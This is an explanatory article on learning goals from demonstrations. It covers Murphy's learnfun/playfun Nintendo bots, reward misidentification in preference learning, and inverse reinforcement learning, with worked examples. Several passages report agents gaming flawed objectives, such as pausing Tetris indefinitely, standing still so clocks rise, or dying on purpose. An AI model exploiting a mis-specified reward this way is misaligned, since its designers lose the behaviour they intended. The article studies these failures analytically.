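# Inferring a Goal from the Variables That Rise in Demonstrations

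## Goals, demonstrations and rising variables

One way to work out what an agent wants is to watch it act and see which variables rise. A program records a player at a game, notes which of the recorded numbers go up, and infers that the player wants them to go up. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, built a Nintendo-playing program on the assumption that "winning always consists of a value going up". Radji, Michel and Piteau (2025) used a similar rule when they built *Octax*, a collection of 21 simple arcade games for training game-playing programs. To find where each game stores its score, they monitored memory while people played, treating rising values as likely scores and falling values as likely lives or health.

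The method is attractive because it avoids writing the goal down by hand, which nobody knows how to do precisely for most tasks outside games. Robotics has a similar method, the progress model, which estimates from observations how far a task has advanced. Progress models often learn from recordings in which later frames count as closer to completion. A weakness of both methods is that many variables rise while things go well, and the player may care about none of them.

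### Four snapshots of a game

A state variable is a recorded quantity that describes the situation at a given moment, such as a score, a position, a clock or a byte of memory. A demonstration is a recording of an agent performing a task. The recording may or may not include the agent's actions. Here is a small demonstration from an invented game with five state variables.

| Snapshot | Level | Position | Score | Clock | Enemy health |
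|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

A human viewer sees this as a story in which the player runs to the right, hits an enemy, finishes the level, starts the next one back near the left edge, then advances again and does the enemy more damage. Position drops from 7 to 1 because a new level has started, so the viewer doesn't see the drop as a setback. Most viewers would guess that the player wants to get through the levels or beat the enemy, and would ignore the clock.

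Without the column headings, the recording is five columns of numbers. A program that looks for monotone variables, meaning variables that never fall during the recording, keeps the first, third and fourth columns and discards the other two. The fourth column, which is the clock, rises at all three steps, while the third rises at two and the first at only one. On this evidence, the clock is the leading candidate for the player's goal.

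Recordings of this kind contain unlabeled state: variables with no indication of what they mean or whether the demonstrator cares about them. The Atari 2600 console, for example, has 128 bytes of memory. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which turned the console's games into a standard test for learning programs, reports that those bytes must hold everything about the game in progress, including object locations, timers and health indicators. Nothing marks one byte as a score and another as a timer, so in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) had to consult annotated game code to tell them apart. Of their 308 labels across 22 games, only 49 were for scores, clocks, lives and other displays, while well over a third gave the positions of enemies and other large objects. A program that searches such memory for the player's goal must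 therefore sort through many variables that change without reflecting that goal.

People start a new game with prior knowledge about objects. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) asked people to finish a small platform game without telling them its goal, with 120 players for each version. With ordinary graphics, the average player took 1.8 minutes, and nearly everyone fetched the key before reaching the door. When the researchers drew the objects and ladders as plain colored blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. When they hid all the visual object cues they had studied, the average time rose to about 20 minutes. The study does not directly measure goal inference from demonstrations, because participants played the game themselves, but it suggests that observers who think a player obviously wants the key are relying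 heavily on what they already know about keys.

### Why a variable rises

In the example, the level number may well be the goal, since the player wants it higher and would take another route if that worked better. Position is only a means, because the player moves right to reach the exit and would move left if the exit were there. If the exit never moves in the recording, we can't tell from it which variable is the goal. Trained agents can face the same problem. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites it as a case where agents can mistake running to the right for the real goal of getting the coin.

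A by-product, or incidental correlate, is a variable that changes with success in the data although the demonstrator does not want it. Suppose a game plays a chime with every point, and one byte of memory counts the chimes. The count rises exactly when the score rises, yet a player with the sound off would play the same way. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives a driving example. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a program may learn to reward braking when the light is on, although the light is not why the driver brakes.

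A clock rises whatever the player does, even if the player is losing or has put the controller down, so one recording of somebody playing badly is enough to cast doubt on it as the goal. The chime counter is harder to rule out because it stays low whenever the score stays low. To tell it apart from the score, someone would have to break the link between chimes and points, for instance by recording a game with the sound code switched off.

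Some goals show up as falling variables. Enemy health in the example drops from 5 to 2, and a rule that looks only for rises ignores it. Murphy ran into this problem with *The Karate Kid*, where the main aim is to reduce the opponent's health, because his program could track only bytes that go up. Including falling variables only partly helps, because the player's own health also falls, and the player wants to keep it high. In Airplane, a bombing game in *Octax*, the reward goes up as the count of remaining targets goes down. Rising variables can also mislead. In Rocket, another *Octax* game, one of the rising counters records how many rockets the player has used up, and the game ends when it reaches nine.

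The role of a variable depends on what the player wants, which we may not be able to tell from the numbers alone. Score and enemy health add up to 5 in all four snapshots. The player might want points and hit the enemy to get them, or might want the enemy gone and earn points as a by-product. The snapshots fit both readings equally well. Even a clock can be the goal. In the *Octax* version of Space Flight, where a ship crosses an asteroid field, the score goes up by one for every frame the player survives.

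### Rewards, policies and two ways to learn them

Describing how a guess about a goal becomes behavior requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or step, and the learner looks for a policy that makes the total large. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that the reward signal defines the agent's goal in this framework. A wrong reward function therefore gives the learner a different goal from the intended one, even if the learning itself works well.

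A feature is a state variable, or a quantity computed from several, that the reward function may use. Combining variables produces many candidates. The Atari console's 128 bytes of memory hold 1,024 bits, and *The Arcade Learning Environment* describes a learner that received every bit plus a feature for every pair of bits, which adds 523,776 more. With that many candidates, some will rise alongside success by chance.

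The simplest reward function is a weighted sum of features. For the invented game it would be

reward = w₁ × level + w₂ × position + w₃ × score + w₄ × clock + w₅ × enemy health

The rule "whatever never falls is wanted" amounts to choosing the weights (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). A player who cares only about beating the enemy has the weights (0, 0, 0, 0, −1).

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's policy is the best one. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) frames the task as finding weights whose best policy produces, on average, the same feature totals as the demonstrator. This is harder than listing the variables that rise, because the program also needs to know what would have happened under other actions. For example, if the clock ticks at the same rate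 under every action, then wanting it higher explains none of the player's choices.

Preference learning starts from judgments about which of two recordings is better. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compares short clips of behavior, and the aim is a reward function that could have generated those choices. A common way to fit one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, also use. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two recordings, the probability that the judge prefers B is

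P(B preferred) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

We can split the four snapshots into a first half and a second half, and suppose the judge prefers the second. A reward equal to the score gives the halves totals of 1 and 4, and so predicts this choice with probability 0.95. A reward equal to minus the enemy's health gives totals of −9 and −6, and the same probability. A reward equal to the level gives a probability of 0.88. The clock, with totals of 21 and 25, fits best, at 0.98. Only position predicts the wrong choice, giving the second half a probability of 0.05. One comparison is very little data, but a thousand more would not help if the judge always preferred the later half.

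### Fitting the data and training a policy

Researchers usually check a learned reward by setting some judgments aside during fitting and testing whether the reward predicts them. A good result means that the reward works on recordings like those used to fit it. Training a policy on the reward is a harder test, because training searches for high reward and may lead the policy into situations that no recording covers.

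Tien and colleagues call this failure reward misidentification. It occurs when a learned reward predicts held-out judgments well but a policy trained on it behaves poorly. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, so the distance between spoon and mouth and the signed difference between their positions shrink together. The learned reward favored a lower signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth and moved behind the patient's head. This reward got 97.6% of the held-out comparisons right, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only about 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

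Rewarding the clock in the four snapshots carries a similar risk. If every game lasts equally long, this gives all policies the same reward and does no harm. But if the game ends when the player dies, a policy can increase its reward by staying alive, for example by standing in a safe corner.

A good policy does not show that the learned reward is good either. In preference learning, the policy and the reward often develop together, with new comparisons drawn from the policy's latest behavior. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze rewards learned this way and used them to train new policies from scratch. In a simulated running task, training the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons improved that policy, but new policies trained on the resulting reward performed worse. The researchers suspect that the comparisons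 had come to cover mostly good running, so the reward gave little guidance to an untrained policy.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Murphy's account of seven Nintendo games is a case study. It can show that a failure happens, and often how, but not how common the failure is, because he picked the games himself. Theory can cover every possible recording at once, provided its assumptions hold. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* notes, such a reward can explain any behavior, so more demonstrations will never rule it out.

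The best evidence on how often a learned reward leads to the wrong behavior, and why, comes from controlled experiments in which researchers write the true reward and hide it from the learner. They can then count the failures and change one thing at a time, such as the number of irrelevant features. These experiments are not very realistic, because the tasks are usually simple simulations, and Tien and McKinney both used a formula instead of a person to supply the judgments.

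Inspection means examining the learned reward directly. Researchers change part of the input, for instance by erasing the score from the screen, and see whether the reward's output changes. Michaud and colleagues argue for this because a bad policy can result from either a wrong reward or failed training. Inspection can reveal that a reward responds to a by-product, but not whether this will spoil the behavior. In one of their grid games, a reward that followed the wrong rule still trained a policy about as good as the true reward did.

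Benchmarks compare a model's outputs with reference labels over many recordings, and their value depends on those labels. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a benchmark made up only of successful, steadily advancing demonstrations cannot distinguish a model that recognizes progress from one that only tracks elapsed time. Robot trials show whether a reward helps a robot learn a task, which is what most people building robots want to know. But the result also depends on how the robot explores, how its policy is designed and how the trial is reset after each attempt, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn that a better policy does not by itself show that the reward measures progress faithfully.

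## Learning to win Nintendo games from rising memory bytes

Murphy's project consists of two programs. Learnfun works out a set of objectives from a short recording of a person playing a Nintendo game. Playfun then plays the game by trying button presses in an emulator, software that imitates the console, and keeping the ones that raise the objectives. Neither program contains rules for any particular game. The programs and results are real, although Murphy published the work on April 1, 2013, in the proceedings of SIGBOVIK, a joke conference for computer scientists.

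The console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Its games usually keep important facts at fixed addresses. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world and another the current level. Learnfun works from copies of all 2,048 bytes, taken about 60 times a second, and ignores the picture and the sound. Murphy based it on the assumption that winning means a rising value, which he kept crude on purpose to see how well such a simple idea could work.

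### Ordering the bytes

One byte is often not enough to record progress. A player who finishes World 1-4 of Super Mario Bros. goes on to World 2-1, so the level number drops from 4 to 1 although the player has advanced. A lexicographic ordering solves this by ranking situations by world first, and by level only if the worlds are equal, so (2, 1) ranks above (1, 4). The same ordering works for scores that are too large for one byte. It can also combine unrelated bytes, such as the world, the number of lives and part of the score.

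More exactly, let M₁, …, Mₙ be successive copies of the memory. An ordering L is a list of different addresses L₁, …, Lₖ. Two copies are tied under L if they hold the same value at every address on the list. If they are not tied, the first address at which they differ decides, and the copy with the larger value there ranks higher. Murphy looks for orderings with three properties:

- An ordering is valid if no copy of the memory ranks below the copy before it.
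- It is tight if every address on the list does some work. For each address there must be two neighboring copies that are tied on all the earlier addresses and show a rise at this one.
- It is maximal if no other address can go on the end of the list while keeping the ordering valid and tight.

The tightness condition excludes bytes that never change. Such a byte could otherwise sit anywhere in the list without affecting any comparison, so learnfun would produce huge numbers of equivalent orderings.

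The procedure for building an ordering is short:

1. Start with an empty list, under which all copies of the memory are tied.
2. Find the neighboring pairs of copies that are still tied under the current list.
3. Among the unused addresses, keep those whose value never falls in any of these pairs and rises in at least one.
4. If there are none, stop. Otherwise pick one at random, add it to the end of the list and go back to step 2.

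Step 3 applies only to pairs that are still tied, so the value at an address may fall whenever the value at an earlier address on the list has risen. This is how the level number can follow the world number on the list.

### The four snapshots again

The invented game from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Its five variables change as follows.

| Variable | Snapshot 1 to 2 | Snapshot 2 to 3 | Snapshot 3 to 4 |
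|---|---|---|---|
| Level | same | up | same |
| Position | up | down | up |
| Score | up | same | up |
| Clock | up | up | up |
| Enemy health | down | same | down |

When the list is empty, all three neighboring pairs are tied, so the program can start with any of the monotone variables: level, score or clock. That choice affects what it can add next.

| First choice | Pairs still tied | Possible second choices |
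|---|---|---|
| Level | 1–2 and 3–4 | Position, score or clock |
| Score | 2–3 | Level or clock |
| Clock | None | None |

If the program picks the clock first, no two neighboring snapshots remain tied, so nothing else can go on the list and the clock becomes the whole objective. The other two choices each allow one more variable before every tie is broken, so there are six possible orderings in all.

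One of the six, level followed by position, comes close to the human viewer's interpretation. Because level comes first, the drop in position at the start of a new level no longer counts against position. None of the six includes enemy health.

If the program picks evenly among the candidates at each step, it produces the clock alone one time in three, and level followed by position only one time in nine. The clock appears somewhere in the list 11 times out of 18. Even when the clock comes second, as in "score, then clock", a player who stands still and scores nothing counts as making progress, because the score is unchanged and the clock has gone up.

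### Slices and weights

In real recordings, Mario sometimes has to step back to get around an obstacle, and a single step back rules out his horizontal position for first place in an ordering. One ordering that learnfun built from a whole 4,000-frame recording of Super Mario Bros. has 43 addresses. The byte that holds the current level is in 33rd place, so it matters only when the 32 bytes before it are tied. The ordering's value stays flat for long stretches of play and climbs smoothly between levels, when the game ignores the controller. Murphy thinks the climbing bytes are probably timers.

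Learnfun therefore repeats the procedure on many selections of frames, or slices. It builds 50 orderings from the whole recording, starting after the first button press to skip the startup period. It builds three more from each tenth of the recording, to catch stretches with an unusual aim, such as a swimming level. Others come from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart, which skip over brief setbacks. Murphy looked at graphs of the results and thought the 100-frame spacing gave the best objectives.

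An ordering that is valid on one slice may go up and down over the rest of the recording, so learnfun gives each ordering a weight. It first collects every combination of values that the ordering's addresses take during the recording, removes duplicates and sorts the rest from lowest to highest. The value fraction of a moment is its place in this sorted list, counting from zero, divided by the length of the list. The weight is

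weight = value fraction at the last frame − value fraction at the first frame

Murphy originally wrote this as a sum of the changes from each frame to the next. The middle terms cancel, so the weight depends only on the first and last frames. If the weight is negative, learnfun sets it to zero, so the ordering has no effect.

Suppose a slice contains only snapshots 1 and 2. Position, score and clock all rise between them, so each makes a complete ordering. Over the full recording, position is 2, 7, 1 and then 5, and these values sort to 1, 2, 5 and 7. Position starts in second place and ends in third, so its weight is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. Score has the values 0, 1 and 3 after removing the duplicate, and its weight is 2/3. The clock's weight is 3/4, the highest possible with four snapshots.

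The weighting correctly marks down position, which rose in the slice and later fell, but it ranks the clock highest. Murphy describes the ideal objective as one that starts at its lowest value, ends at its highest and rises steadily in between, and a clock fits that description better than almost anything a player would care about. The six orderings from the full set of snapshots do no better, since each also has a weight of 3/4.

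A one-byte frame counter returns to zero after 256 frames, or about four seconds. Over a longer slice, it is valid only if a slower byte that rises at each wraparound comes before it in the ordering, just as the world number must come before the level number.

### A bug that looked like a search problem

Playfun builds its moves mostly from ten-frame pieces of the human player's own button presses, which Murphy calls motifs. It keeps 40 possible futures, each a sequence of presses 50 to 800 frames long. It tries the first ten frames of every future as a candidate move in the emulator, plays the futures from there, and compares the memory at the end with the memory at the start. It then commits to the most promising ten frames, replaces the worst futures and begins again. Because it can restore any saved state, a bad attempt wastes only computing time. Playing 16 seconds of a game took about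 an hour on a fast desktop computer.

According to Murphy, the simplest way to compare two memories is to add up the weights of the objectives that have risen. Under this rule, an ordering that begins with the score treats a gain of one point the same as a gain of a thousand.

Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of processor time on one spot in World 1-2 of Super Mario Bros. A ledge there holds four coins and ends in a wall. Mario would jump up to get the coins, which raise the score, and then stay against the wall until time ran out. To move forward, he had to turn around and drop down among the enemies. While he stayed on the ledge, the frame counter and the music cursor, a byte that tracks the position in the soundtrack, kept rising.

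This looked like a failure to plan ahead, so Murphy added a backtracking routine that returned to an earlier point and tried replacing the recent button presses with random, reversed or shortened ones. Mario still got stuck. While writing the paper, Murphy noticed that his code calculated the weights wrongly. It behaved as if an extra first frame had a value fraction of zero, so each weight equaled the final value fraction. An ordering that began at 0.9 and fell to 0.5 should have had no weight, but the code gave it a weight of 0.5.

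After Murphy fixed the bug, Mario jumped up for the coins, came down almost immediately and finished the level on the first try. Murphy came to think that a simpler search might be enough and that the objectives needed work instead. The successful runs after the fix are the paper's best evidence for separating the objectives from the search, because the fix changed the weights and not the search. There were only about three such runs, all of World 1-2. The fix did not help with clocks, because a clock that starts at its lowest value gets the same weight with or without the bug.

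### Results on seven games

Murphy then ran the programs on six other games, using the settings he had tuned on Super Mario Bros. and a brief recording of himself playing each one. He reports the results of his first run on every new game he tried, including the poor ones.

| Game | How far playfun got |
|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | Finished the first two levels reliably, but lost too many lives in the third |
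| Hudson's Adventure Island | Finished several levels and lost its last life in a cave |
| Pac-Man | Died on the first level with 13 dots left |
| The Karate Kid | Reached the final round of the opening tournament and lost on a tie |
| Bubble Bobble | Reached level 5, where Murphy stopped the run |
| Color a Dinosaur | Colored two dinosaurs, apparently at random |
| Tetris | Cleared no lines |

In The Karate Kid and Bubble Bobble, playfun got further than the recording it had learned from, so its objectives were of some use in situations the human player had not shown it. It also found moves few people would try. In Super Mario Bros., any contact with an enemy counts as a stomp if Mario is moving downward, even when the enemy is above him, and playfun used this to bounce off a second enemy in midair and reach a platform.

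It is less clear how much of the success comes from the inferred goal, because the motifs also carry information about how to play. For Mario, they consist mostly of holding right, with or without the jump button. Murphy notes that an early version, which picked the motif with the best immediate result, did little better than playing motifs at random. He doesn't report running the final search with arbitrary objectives, a test that would show what the learned objectives contribute.

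A comparison between playfun and a bot with hand-written goals is suggestive at best. In the forum thread *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, Patashu pointed out that an earlier bot, BisqBot, had to be programmed to treat moving right as good and dying as bad in Super Mario Bros. Another member noted that BisqBot got several worlds into the game, while playfun reached only World 1-3. But BisqBot was built for that game and searched differently, so its better result can't be credited entirely to better goals.

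### Goals that the objectives left out

The Karate Kid has the clearest example of a goal that learnfun cannot express, because the player has to lower the opponent's health and learnfun looks for values that rise. A better search would not have added this goal to the objective. Playfun's fighter used up his strongest kicks right away, threw punches when nobody was near and sometimes faced the wrong way. In the final round he and his opponent reached zero health at the same moment, and he lost because the game awards ties to the computer's fighter.

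Murphy suggested giving each address a direction, so that an ordering could require some bytes to rise and others to fall. He also recognized the risk that most short recordings could then be explained by some ordering. In the four snapshots, this change would make enemy health a fourth possible first choice, but it would not change the clock's place.

The program wasted lives in several games. Right after finishing World 1-2 for the first time, Mario jumped into an easy pit at the start of World 1-3. Murphy attributes this to the objectives not including lives and to going back one screen being only a small loss. He adds that the other futures were probably making little progress in a level that needs many precise jumps, so the search may also have contributed. Adventure Island's hero sometimes jumped into holes too, probably for the same reason. In Bubble Bobble, the player's dinosaur wasted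 lives early on because dying looked like a quick way to get back to the corner.

Playfun became careful only near the end of a game. In Bubble Bobble, its dinosaur avoided danger once he was on his last life. Scimeca describes the same change in a later video of the shooting game Gradius in *‘Playfun’ is an artificial intelligence that kicks butt at old Nintendo games*. The program killed itself when trapped by bullets until it had one life left, and then it played very well. Scimeca suggests that it then understood what was at stake. A simpler explanation is that losing a spare life changes little in memory, while the end of the game sends the player back to the title screen and may wipe out the score, the level and everything else.

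Even then, the loss has to happen within the stretch of play the search examines. In Super Mario Bros., the memory changes little between Mario's death and when he reappears. Murphy therefore had to make the longest futures long enough to include Mario's return, and regretted that this relied on knowledge of the game.

Playfun's failure at Pac-Man is closer to a pure search failure. The player's goal is the score, which rises with every dot. Playfun was very good at dodging ghosts and slipped through tiny gaps between them. But late in the level, Pac-Man was so far from the remaining dots that none of the futures Playfun tried reached one. Every move then looked about equally good by score, and he ran into the ghosts. Murphy thought a good planner could probably finish the game with the score as its only objective.

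Color a Dinosaur has no goal. The player fills in parts of a picture, and any coloring is as good as any other. Learnfun still produces an ordering if any byte rises, so its output doesn't show whether the player was trying to achieve something.

### Waiting and pausing

While Murphy was developing playfun, its futures sometimes all turned into waiting. The program gives more weight to motifs that seem to bring progress, and pressing nothing usually raised some objectives, because frame counters and the music cursor advance by themselves. The "press no buttons" motif therefore gained weight until it displaced all the others. Murphy limited the weights and kept a few futures completely random. This prevented waiting from taking over the search, but waiting still counted as progress under the objectives.

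Clocks also worked against one of his backtracking tools, which shortened a sequence of button presses by cutting out parts that achieved nothing. If an objective includes a frame counter, the shorter sequence scores lower than a longer one that reaches the same place, because the counter has risen less.

Pausing has the same attraction, and in Bubble Bobble it was useful. The human player has to press the start button twice to enter the game, so the motifs include that button, which pauses the game during play. On its last life, playfun would pause when things looked bad. Murphy thinks the paused game probably looked like modest progress because the music cursor was still moving. During the pause, playfun kept replacing its worst futures. After one pause of about a thousand frames, it found a good future, unpaused and quickly killed three monsters. The pause had given it more time to search,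 and Murphy suggested letting the program skip a turn so that it could get this time without the start button.

In Tetris, playfun paused just before the piece that would have ended the game, and never unpaused. Continuing in any way led to the end of the game, while pausing kept the score. Pausing would be better even without a clock, since staying the same ranks above a loss. Murphy's graphs for Tetris also show what appear to be frame counters among the objectives, rising smoothly through the whole recording. A more thorough search might have kept the game out of that position for longer, but it would not have removed the reason to pause.

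Removing the start button from the recording would prevent the pauses. In his August 2013 instructions for the released code, copied on Ecosyste.ms, Murphy recommends keeping only one frame of the button press, at the beginning, though he lets users decide whether editing the recording is cheating. He adds that a program that pauses a lot probably has no idea what it is doing. Without the button, the player can't increase the clock by pausing, but it can still do so by standing still.

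### Why Tetris went wrong before the pause

Before playfun paused the game, it stacked the pieces so badly that Murphy called the placement worse than random. He explains that placing a piece earns a few points, which rewarded the program for putting pieces down quickly but not for packing them neatly. A reader of Hackaday's *Teaching a computer to play Mario seemingly through voodoo* (2013) similarly suggested that the 40 points for clearing a line on the first level may be too few to compete with the points for dropping pieces if the program doesn't look far enough ahead.

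According to *Nintendo Tetris AI Revisited*, the game awards 40, 100, 300 or 1,200 points for clearing one, two, three or four lines at once. But playfun would not have pursued those points, partly because of how it searches. A row is ten squares wide and each piece covers four, so filling a row takes at least three well-placed pieces, and futures made from random motifs will rarely include that.

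Although the score was the right byte to follow, the way playfun compares memories is the other obstacle. If it checks only whether an objective has risen, and not by how much, a future that drops one piece and a future that clears four lines both count as a rise in the score, so making lines worth more would not help. Clearing them would matter mainly because it postpones the end of the game, and only in futures long enough to get that far. This fits Murphy's run, in which he saw a little sensible play as the screen filled up, probably when some futures began to include the end of the game.

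### Later games

Murphy's three videos of the program cover games that are not in the paper. Going To Maine (2013), in *l2p, AI*, linked to the second video that August, and viewers' comments there mention the name-entry screen of The Legend of Zelda and an opponent from the boxing game Punch-Out!!. Scimeca reports that playfun failed badly at Zelda. This may be because a player explores Zelda's map in every direction, so no short list of bytes rises steadily as the game goes well. Scimeca's own explanation, that Zelda's goal is harder to put into numbers than Gradius's score, seems less exact, since Zelda also stores its state in memory as numbers, including the player's position and items.

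In *Learnfun and Playfun*, the abstract of a conference talk, Murphy says that the approach works on "dozens of games without modification" and promises some "hilariously bad" results. In his instructions for the code, he says more modestly that it more or less works for easy games. He doesn't define what counts as working in either text. Reaching level 5 of Bubble Bobble and coloring a dinosaur might both count, so the claim isn't a success rate.

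The tests show that one crude rule, with the same settings, can produce competent play in several games and absurd play in others. They are weaker evidence of why, because Murphy usually had one recording and one run per game, and he explained the failures by watching the play and looking at graphs. He deliberately didn't check which objectives included the score in Super Mario Bros., to avoid being tempted to tune the program to that game. This makes the results on other games more believable, but it leaves many of his explanations as informed guesses. To settle them, he would have had to run the same search with the correct goal written in by hand, or the learned objectives with a much better search.

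### Discounting what rises anyway

In the forum thread, Patashu suggested handling clocks by having the program detect which variables go up no matter what happens and gradually give them less weight. Playfun has most of the features this would need, since it can return to a saved moment, try different button presses and check which bytes rise every time.

Patashu also saw a problem with the idea. A counter that seems to rise regardless of how well the player is doing may stop while the character is dying, so it does carry some information about the player's progress. A recording of good play may contain few deaths or none, which would give the program little chance to learn this. Murphy had considered asking for a second recording that showed the player dying, and expected it to help in many ways, but he left it out because it would have complicated learnfun's output. The remedy also would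 not separate the score from a counter that rises only when the score does, like the chime counter in the previous section.

Still, it would add a comparison that inverse reinforcement learning relies on and learnfun never makes, between what the bytes did and what they would have done if the player had pressed something else. Learnfun finds its objectives from the memory alone and records the player's button presses only to cut them into motifs.

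## How inverse reinforcement learning weighs unlabeled variables

Inverse reinforcement learning gives weight to a variable when the demonstrator's result for that variable differs from what other policies would have produced. This comparison requires a simulator or some other model of how the environment responds to actions.

### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early version of this comparison. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each between 0 and 1. For any policy π, they define the feature expectations μ(π) as the average totals of the features over an episode:

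μ(π) = average of [φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here φ(sₜ) is the list of feature values in the state at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The average reward of a policy is w · μ(π), the sum of each weight times its matching total. Two policies with the same totals therefore earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the demonstrator's totals does as well as the demonstrator, even if it never finds out what the demonstrator wanted.

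Their algorithm looks for such a match in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and measure its totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is tiny, stop.
4. Otherwise train the best policy for those weights, measure its totals, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. In one style, he drove off the road on the right but came back onto it to hit cars. In another, he stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting any that were in the way. He was in a collision 6% of the time in both styles, so the collision rate doesn't distinguish them.

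The learned weights distinguish a driver who aimed at cars from one who hit them while keeping to the middle lane. For the first driver, collisions got a weight of 0.108, the largest of the six that the paper lists. For the second, collisions got 0.009 and being in the middle lane got 0.813. A plausible reason is that any policy that holds the middle lane hits the same cars, so a reward for the lane already accounts for the crashes. This is an encouraging example of a method telling a goal from a by-product, but it is only an illustration, because Abbeel and Ng picked each policy by inspection and, as they point out, their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

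### The maximum-entropy gradient

Many sets of weights can make the same demonstrations look optimal, and many mixtures of policies can produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the second problem by choosing, among all the ways of spreading probability over paths that match the totals, the one that shows no further preference between paths. When actions have predictable results, this gives

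P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) is the list of feature totals along the path and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry model, except that each path competes with every other possible path instead of one alternative recording.

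The program then adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The logarithm of P is w · f(path) − log Z, and the slope of log Z with respect to the weights is the average of f under the current model. The direction in which to move the weights is therefore

gradient = average totals in the demonstrations − average totals under the current weights

The program moves the weights a small step along the gradient, computes the new behavior and repeats. When the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing.

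Ziebart and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records and 22 features such as road type, speed and kinds of turn. Given the start and end of a trip not used in training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route instead gave 72.4%. The learned weights help predict routes, but the test can't show whether drivers care about each feature or about something correlated with it.

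### A goal, a by-product and a clock

In one example game, an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The program records three variables that start at zero: a score, a counter that rises whenever the game plays its scoring sound, and a clock. Each feature is how much one variable rises in a step, so the feature's total over an episode is that variable's final value.

| | Score | Sound counter | Clock |
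|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Comparison policy that survives | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Gradient | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Comparison policy that dies at step 60 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Gradient | 20 | 20 | 40 |

When the demonstrations are compared with the policy that survives, the gradient for the clock's weight is zero. If all three weights start at zero and the program moves them by a hundredth of the gradient, the clock's weight stays at 0 and the other two become 0.2.

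The sound counter ties with the score, as the chime counter did earlier, and further rounds never separate them because their entries in the gradient are always equal. Any difference between their starting weights stays the same, so the starting values decide how the weight is divided. Breaking the tie requires information beyond these recordings, such as a sentence that names the goal or a correction from a person.

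The clock has the largest entry in the gradient against the policy that dies at step 60, and the new weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose the learner can either hide in a corner, ending with totals of 0, 0 and 100, or take risks and end with 20, 20 and 60. Hiding earns 40 and taking risks earns 32, so it hides. The next comparison is against this hiding policy, and its gradient of (30, 30, 0) moves the weights to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Taking risks now earns 44 and hiding still earns 40, so the learner takes risks.

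However, the updates can never lower the clock's weight, because no policy can get past step 100 and so the clock's entry can never be negative. This may do little harm in this game, because the score's weight can grow until the learner plays well. But reusing the reward in a version with no time limit could produce a player that stalls.

The size of an entry also depends on units. If the clock counted tens of steps, its entry would be 4 instead of 40. Abbeel and Ng limit this problem by requiring every feature to lie between 0 and 1, but someone still has to choose the scale.

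When the real goal depends on time, the comparison has a clear advantage over counting rises. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses two standard control tasks. CartPole gives one point for every step that a pole on a cart stays upright, while Acrobot takes one point away for every step until a two-link arm reaches a given height. Policies trained on the true rewards keep the pole up for 500 steps and raise the arm in about 73. Policies trained on randomly chosen features last about 8 steps in CartPole and use up all 500 in Acrobot. If we added a clock to the features and used these policies for comparison, its entry would be about +492 in CartPole and −427 in Acrobot, whereas Learnfun's rule would treat a rising clock as good in both.

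For the same reason, falling variables need no special treatment. If the demonstrator leaves the enemy with less health than the comparison policy does, enemy health gets a negative weight. Learnfun could not express this goal of lowering enemy health in The Karate Kid.

### Knowing which way a feature counts

A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature totals also reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, show that a learner can outperform the demonstrator if it knows whether more of each feature is good or bad.

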